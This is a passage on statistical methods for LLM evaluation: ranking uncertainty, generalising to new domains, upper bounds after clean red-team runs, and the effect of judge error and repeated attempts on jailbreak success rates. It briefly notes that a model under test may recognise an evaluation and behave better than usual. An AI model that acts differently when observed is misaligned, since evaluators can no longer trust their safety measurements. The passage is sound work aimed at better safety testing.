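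Whether models look different can depend on what is counted as an observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the same 15 models with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations of subject, question and wording as independent, the models separated clearly. When they treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The average difference between any two models was the same in both analyses. Using wordings as the observations separated the models about as clearly as using all the combinations, even with only 57 wordings. The wider intervals therefore came from differences between subjects, not from having fewer observations.

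### What a rank leaves out

A rank doesn't show how well a model performs. A model could be first of 15 on a new task and still fail most of it, so a company that needs 80% accuracy can't decide from a rank whether to use the model. A rank also doesn't show how much better one model is than the next. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted a difference only if it exceeded two percentage points, even the intervals based on all 570,000 combinations overlapped. They recommend reporting scores alongside rank intervals.

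Ranks also depend on which models are compared. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that a common test based on average ranks can find a significant difference between two algorithms when they are compared within one set of algorithms and none within another. The paired tests in the two-level method avoid most of this problem by comparing two models directly, but adding ten weak models to a leaderboard would still place every good model ten places further from the bottom.

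Ranks are useful mainly because they may carry over to new tasks better than scores do. If a new task is harder for every model, all the scores fall but the order can stay the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models are in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time.

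That figure is too optimistic for the choice most buyers face. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations, but a buyer usually compares recent models of similar strength. Single tasks are also harder to predict than whole benchmarks. Across the 16 AI systems compared in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one common factor explained 67% of the variation in results between benchmarks but only 32% between individual tasks. Some of that drop is probably noise, because a result on one task is less precise than an average over many.

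### Why the new task may not resemble the old ones

Every guarantee so far assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the tested ones, but a user usually knows something about how it differs from them. In the invented benchmark, scores fall steadily with the size of the subgroup, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. If subject E is a small specialty with little written about it, D's score probably predicts E's better than A's does, and 3/5 is no longer the right probability.

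Predictions about an untested kind of task can be wrong by a large factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science benchmarks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Horizons within the first group differed by a factor of only about four, so those results alone gave no reason to expect such a gap. The developers of one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and the other benchmarks did not require accurate clicking.

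METR's estimates for single benchmarks are noisy, but a factor of 40 is too large for noise to explain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A prediction for an untested task is also more likely to be too high than too low, though METR does not know by how much. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them. Developers may also choose fields where they expect quick progress.

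Practice on a kind of task also affects a model's rank. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more consistent when every model first adapted to the task, so some of the original disagreement came from differences in familiarity. A model that leads on well-known benchmarks because of such practice may lose its lead on a task that is new to all the models.

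Evaluators can check a prediction method by leaving out each tested domain in turn and predicting its result from the others. *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (2025) describes this check for rankings of computer vision methods, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the problem is far from solved. The check can't validate the range from 40% to 90% in the invented benchmark, because the lowest and highest subgroups always fall outside the range of the others, so exactly two of the four predictions would fail whatever the scores were. The check is more useful when the prediction draws on other information, such as the amount of training data in each language.

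Testing a few items from the new subject is usually far more informative than any of these predictions, and it doesn't require assuming that the new subject resembles the others. If the model answered 3 of 5 representative questions in subject E correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 23% to 88%, which is narrower than the 4% to 99% predicted from the other four subjects. With 12 of 20 correct, it would run from 39% to 78%.

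## Interpreting red-team runs that find few or no failures

A red team that sends 520 harmful requests and gets no harmful response has observed a failure rate of 0%. The ordinary confidence interval formula fails here, as it does for a perfect score on a small subgroup. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a study has an adverse event. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that studies often report no interval in that case. But an exact upper bound is easy to derive.

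### The upper bound after zero failures

Suppose each prompt independently produces a failure with probability p. The chance of a clean run, meaning one with no failures in n prompts, is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a red-team run of 520 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

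Taking logarithms turns the equation into n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. For 520 prompts, the rule gives a bound of 0.58%.

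The bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.71%, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A report should state which of the two it uses.

The method extends to runs with a few failures. After k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a run would have a 5% chance of producing k or fewer failures. One failure in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.91%, and two give 1.21%. If the developer fixes the one failure and reruns the same prompts, a clean result doesn't justify the 0.57% bound for zero failures, because the developer designed the fix around one of those prompts.

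Suppose the 520 prompts cover ten harm categories, with 52 prompts in each. If the run finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on each category's failure rate is 5.6%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni method allows each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the bound to 9.7%. The pooled bound of 0.57% applies only to the average rate across categories. A model that failed on 5% of requests in one category and never in the others would have an average rate of 0.5%, which is within the pooled bound.

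Averaging the category bounds is also a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Here the average would be 5.6%, ten times the pooled bound. A model that failed at that rate in every category would pass all 520 prompts only about once in 10 trillion runs.

### How much a clean run should change a belief

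Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean run should move someone from believing in an elevated failure rate, p, towards believing in an acceptable one, rp. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, since safety reports commonly claim to have halved a rate. By Bayes' rule, a clean run multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

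A run with no failures is much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance after it. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07 and that chance falls to about 7%.

Setting Λ equal to a target τ and solving for n gives the number of prompts required:

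n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

The table shows Kaur's figures for r = 0.5. Its second row uses a simpler standard that Kaur calls false certification, which is the chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, that a model with failure rate p passes all n prompts.

| What a clean run should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds of the higher rate by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
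| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How strict to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as harmful as delaying a safe one, deploying and delaying have equal expected harm when the odds of the elevated rate are 1/L. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds therefore needs the standard in the last row.

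If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 520 prompts will find no failures 59% of the time. The chance that a model with a clean run has this failure rate is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the rate was before the run. The second row is the upper-bound calculation done in reverse, since 299 is the smallest number of prompts without a failure that brings the bound below 1%.

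Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, enough to keep false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100 items, which is too few for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. At that size, a run with no failures can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

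### Two candidate rates are a simplification

Kaur's pessimism about rare failures depends little on the choice of a halved rate. If the alternative to a 0.1% rate is instead a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts give a Λ of 0.59 rather than 0.77, and dividing the odds by ten still takes 2,302 prompts rather than 4,602. Smaller improvements need many more prompts. If the acceptable rate is 90% of the elevated one, dividing the odds by ten takes about 23,000.

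However, considering only two rates can produce odd conclusions. When the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, which is evidence for the lower rate because the two rates predict 5.2 and 2.6 failures, both more than one. But someone who hoped the model would never fail would reasonably take the same failure as evidence that the model is less safe.

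Uncertainty about a failure rate often spans several orders of magnitude. For example, an evaluator might consider five rates equally likely, then run 520 prompts and see no failures.

| Failure rate | Probability before the run | Chance of a clean run | Probability after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 59% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 95% | 37% |
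| 0.001% | 20% | 99.5% | 39% |

The clean run nearly eliminates the two highest rates, but makes the 0.1% rate slightly more probable than before. An evaluator therefore learns a great deal about whether the failure rate is 1% or more, but very little about whether it is 0.1%.

Given these starting beliefs, the average of the five rates after the run is 0.03%, so using the 0.57% upper bound to estimate future failures would give a number about twenty times too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that conservative bounds can backfire in later calculations of this kind, and recommends using all the available information and the full posterior distribution.

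When a run finds no failures, a Bayesian estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. After 520 clean prompts, the expected failure rate is 0.19% under the flat prior and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. It is usually best to report the upper confidence bound first, since it needs no prior, and to use a posterior distribution for decisions that require an expected number of failures.

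No prior can correct for a mismatch between the test prompts and real requests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. But unless the evaluator can assume some link between test prompts and real ones, a run with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

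### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Showing that one model fails less often than another takes far more data than bounding one model's rate. Suppose an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test, each model needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

prompts. The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal multipliers for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two models' results, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts for each model.

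With 520 prompts per model, Kaur puts the chance of detecting the difference at only 22.6%, yet 299 prompts with no failures are enough to bound one model's rate below 1%. A test can therefore be large enough to support the claim that a model fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts, but too small to support the claim that it is safer than the previous model. For example, if the old model failed four times in 520 prompts and the new one had no failures in 520, the difference would not be statistically significant, because if the models were equally safe, all four failures would come from the old one about 6% of the time.

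### Related prompts weaken a clean result

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent, but red teams often write many variants of one idea. Like questions about the same passage, these variants carry less information than unrelated prompts, as would be the case if the 520 prompts formed 52 families of ten.

Kaur suggests two ways to allow for this. The simpler one divides 520 by the design effect and puts the result into the formula for the bound. Kaur calls this a heuristic, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of seeing no failures. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is then a/(a + b), the correlation within families is 1/(a + b + 1), and the chance that a family of m prompts has no failures is the product of

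(b + j)/(a + b + j), for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

The chance of a run with no failures is this product raised to the power of 52, and the upper bound is the average failure rate at which that chance is 5%. The table compares the two methods.

| Correlation within families | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from the design effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 | 1.96% | 3.12% |
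| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

In this example the heuristic errs on the side of caution. The more serious problem is that a run with no failures gives no information about the correlation, because the evaluator can't see which prompts fail together. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from earlier models or assume a deliberately cautious value.

Failures cluster in practice. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse biological requests that they should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly answered 20 prompts, 9 of which came from a single theme of 12 prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered 22, including 10 from the same theme. Without that theme, the test would have shown just over half as many failures for each model.

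Evaluators don't always have labels for families. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer them from the text of the prompts. They first checked 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. All 15 scored between 0.61 and 0.90. Their method then works as follows:

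1. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together.
2. The software draws a possible number of clusters from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts, and groups the closest prompts into that many clusters.
3. It assumes that attacks in one cluster all have the same success rate, and estimates that rate from the results with a flat prior.
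4. It averages the cluster rates, giving each cluster equal weight.
5. It repeats this 10,000 times and gives more weight to the groupings that better explain the results.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of adversarial prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The sets had 36 to 64 prompts each, and two models with 2.8 billion parameters answered every prompt 25 times. On held-out prompts, the clustering reduced the mean absolute error of predicted success rates by 4% to 73% compared with the same kind of Bayesian model without clusters. In the best case the error fell from 45.5 to 12.2, and in the worst from 22.5 to 21.7. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

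These results suggest that similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but they don't show how to interpret a clean run, because Llewellyn and colleagues deliberately chose prompt sets on which some attacks succeed. Equal weighting also changes the quantity being estimated, as it does in a macro score. On one set, it lowered a model's estimated attack success rate from 31% to 26%.

The main version of the method gave narrower intervals than the ordinary formula in all eight combinations of model and prompt set, which is surprising because allowing for related prompts normally widens an interval. This is probably because the method averages over the clusters already in the benchmark and so leaves out the uncertainty about new clusters. Its intervals are not a reliable bound on the success rate of kinds of attack missing from the benchmark.

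### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 test

Repeated responses to a prompt are related too, so a failure rate should specify whether it counts prompts or responses. An early example is Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported 328 harmful prompts and four cases of a harmful response. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Kaur points out that the model card describes five sampled responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and counts failures by prompt.

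Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is more relevant to a claim about deployment than the share of failed prompts. Kaur notes that nobody can calculate it from the card, which does not give the number of harmful responses. It can still be bounded. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four failed prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. For one of the four, the card mentions failures in about half the responses, which narrows the range to roughly 0.3% to 1.1%.

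Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix the two units. It would give a rate of 0.24% and an upper limit of 0.62%, a fifth of the correct upper limit for prompts.

The choice of unit also matters when there are no failures. If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.18%, while counting only the 328 prompts would give 0.91%. The higher figure is a safe bound on the rate of harmful responses to new prompts, since it would hold even if the evaluator had looked at only one response per prompt. The lower figure holds only if five responses to the same prompt are as informative as responses to five different prompts.

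Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), which announced the model, also described it as twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, based on an internal red-team evaluation. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell how certain the improvement was. For example, a drop from eight failures to four on 328 prompts would be weak evidence, because if two equally safe models had twelve failures in total, the newer one would have four or fewer about one time in five.

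### Adaptive campaigns and known-unsafe models

A skilled red-teamer changes each attempt in response to the last one, so the attempts are neither independent nor alike. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

Counted this way, clean campaigns give very loose bounds. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign would succeed is 95%. After five, it is 45%, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. Treating the 100 attempts in a single clean campaign as independent would instead give a bound of 3%.

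A campaign can still be strong evidence if it nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be its chance of success against an unsafe model and q₀ its chance against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean campaigns is

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign gives Λ = 0.11, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to do the same when the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₁ = 0.9 but q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns give Λ = 0.13, slightly weaker evidence than the single campaign in the first case. A red team's failure is therefore not always informative, even when its success rate is high.

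To estimate q₁, the evaluator has to run the same procedure on a reference model already known to be unsafe. Without that check, a campaign that finds no failures may only mean that the red team was not skilled enough to find the problem. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

The estimate of q₁ is also uncertain. If campaigns succeed against the reference model five times out of five, the one-sided 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 55%. At that bound, with q₀ at 0.1, a clean campaign gives Λ = 0.5 instead of 0.11. Estimating q₀ is harder still because it requires a model that the evaluator has good reason to consider acceptable. The reference results can also overstate the procedure's ability to expose the model under test if that model recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual.

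A trial should also give the model a chance to fail. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on harmful tasks and on harmless versions of them. Claude Opus 5 at high effort took a harmful action in 0.2% of runs on the harmful tasks (about one in 450). But 32% of those runs never finished, usually because the model wrote out its deliberations instead of acting. It also left 34% of the harmless runs unfinished, so not finishing doesn't show that it noticed the danger. *SEAM* therefore does not treat the near-zero rate as evidence that the model is safer at high effort than at low effort.

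### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

After 900 queries with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.33%, which allows anything from no failures to about 300 in a deployment of 90,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) narrow this range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by using information that a pass-or-fail count discards. A query that produced a harmless response may still have had, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and forecast its highest value in a larger set of queries.

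The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability of a particular harmful response directly from the model's output probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
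4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

The line is ln(share) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back to p gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a),

so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two further falls by a third give forecasts of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The test might well have produced no harmful responses at all.

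Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed the observed value by an average of 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

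The forecasts varied more widely than the average suggests, with 72% falling within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to think a model is ready for release.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes little computation but misses other responses that convey the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

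The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt their attempts to the model's responses, but real attackers do adapt. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can change it considerably, and the method provides no interval of its own. Jones and colleagues checked the method for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend further, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they checked.

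## Comparing attack success rates

When a red team finds failures, it usually reports an attack success rate. Developers and researchers often compare two of these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence often doesn't support the conclusion, either because the two rates estimate different quantities or because the judge makes different errors in each. Collecting more data doesn't fix the first problem, just as enrolling more patients wouldn't make it fair to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

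### What the rate estimates

An attack success rate is a share of goals, not of attacks. Each goal is a harmful request, and a red team may make one attempt at it or hundreds. Three choices determine the target quantity:

- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the tested ones represent.
- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful.
- The rule for combining attempts turns several results on one goal into a single success or failure.

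The success criterion alone can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. One method ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judge also scored how specific and convincing the response was. For one of the models, 31 of 50 responses merely restated the request. Both success rates may be accurate, but the first measures how often a model fails to refuse and the second measures how often it appears to give real help.

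### Combining several attempts

Under the most common rule, a goal counts as a success if at least one attempt succeeds. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance of a clean run:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

The attack success rate is the average of this quantity over goals. It depends on how p varies from prompt to prompt as well as on the average of p. The average single-attempt rate is 2% in every row of the table.

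| Single-attempt success rates | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every prompt | 18% | 64% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 4% | 18% | 57% |
| Near zero for most prompts, much higher for a few | 13% | 31% |
| 100% for one prompt in 50, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

The third row uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 9.8. The first and last rows are the extremes. Each extra attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so variation between prompts can only lower the 50-attempt rate. A single-attempt rate of 2% therefore implies only that the 50-attempt rate is between 2% and 64%.

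The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that one method had a lower success rate than another against GPT-4.1 mini after one attempt but a higher rate after 15. They fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each prompt to forecast the success rate after more attempts. Using 100 attempts per prompt, their forecasts of the rate after 1,000 attempts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

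*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal as a success only if all K attempts succeed, which gives an average of pᴷ. With 50 attempts, this average is still 2% in the last row of the table but practically zero in the first. A third rule reports the success rate of the single attack that works best across all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for this rule and for the "at least one success" rule, so readers can't tell from the label which rule a paper used.

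### What repeated sampling does to a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%. The first method could succeed with any of 392 responses per goal, while the second had only one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

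To see how much the extra responses matter, they took 100 of Huang's prompts and drew 49 responses to each from Llama 2 13B Chat at each of many sampling settings. The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses was much higher and rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate on many prompts but left fewer prompts with almost no chance of success, as happens when moving up the table above.

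They then sent 160 unmodified prompts from another comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. That comparison had reported 31% for the same prompts with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, an attack method that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts with the unmodified prompt. These results are evidence about measurement, not about the safety of current systems, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

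Some of the 83% may also be judge error. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. The success rate was 80% when scored by a classifier from Huang's study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, 50% when scored by a language model judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, will flag at least one response for 39.5% of goals whose 50 responses are all harmless.

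### How judge error changes the rate

Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per goal. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. A share α of the responses are harmful and the judge flags TPR of them. The other 1 − α are harmless and it flags FPR of those, so

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

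Suppose systems X and Y both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For X, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the expected observed rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. For Y, they are 0.76 and 0.16, so the expected observed rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. X appears much less safe than Y because the judge flags X's responses more readily, even though the two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Testing more goals would make this false difference look more certain.

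Judges' error rates differ between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36% for the same two models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

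*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of automated judges with 6,642 human labels. In the same kind of test, using samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. These figures probably understate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged. The labels can show how many flagged responses are harmful, but not how many harmful responses the flagging judge missed.

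### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for α gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For X this is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%, and for Y it is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%. The correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. A judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often provides no information about α.

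Dividing by TPR − FPR also multiplies the sampling error, here by 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67. With 520 independent goals, the 95% margin on X's observed rate is 4.2 points, which becomes 7.0 points after the correction. This assumes that the evaluator knows the TPR and FPR exactly. In reality, people have to label a sample of responses to estimate them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance:

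[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here r is the observed rate over n goals, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. With 100 of each, X's margin grows to 11.4 points, and it would still be 8.9 points with an unlimited number of goals.

If people judged 200 randomly chosen goals directly, the margin would be only 6.9 points. An automated judge is therefore not always worth correcting. Lee and colleagues show that, when the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, its accuracy must be above about 85% for correction to work better than using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a set of chatbot comparisons, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

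Correcting the rate is still usually better than leaving it uncorrected. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as for X, using 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction can make the comparison worse when the evaluator applies one system's error rates to another. With X's rates, Y's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60 ≈ 27%, and the false gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. Correcting both with shared error rates gave a difference of −33 points with one judge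 and −22 with a second, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided these significant results in the wrong direction, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system and checking whether it differs between systems. This check is useful but would miss the problem with X and Y, which both have a value of 0.60, so evaluators should also compare TPR and FPR separately. If a goal gets several attempts, evaluators must calculate both rates from the judge's verdict on the whole set of attempts, because a 1% false positive rate per response can become 39.5% per goal.

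### Harm categories with different judge errors

A judge's errors can differ between harm categories as well as between systems. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese safety questions and found that their reliability varied by category. No judge was best at both catching unsafe responses and avoiding false alarms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge's agreement with others on safety was 0.64 for violence and extremism but 0.02 for operational misuse.

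The wording of the judge's instructions affects some categories far more than others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to six models' responses to 400 requests. The measured rate of harmful responses changed by up to 39.6 points for copyright, 5.4 for misinformation and 3.5 for cybercrime. For harassment, the rate was zero under every wording, which is only weak evidence that harassment is easy to judge. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the results vary with the wording but not which version is most accurate.

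When real failures are rare, the false positive rate (FPR) matters most. Suppose the true rate is 2% in two categories and the TPR is 0.90 in both, but the FPR is 1% in the first and 5% in the second. The expected observed rates are 2.8% and 6.7%, so the second category looks more than twice as bad. Correcting each with its own error rates gives 2% for both. But if the evaluator estimated the 5% from 100 harmless responses, that estimate alone would add a margin of about 5 points to the second category's corrected rate, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model ever fails there.

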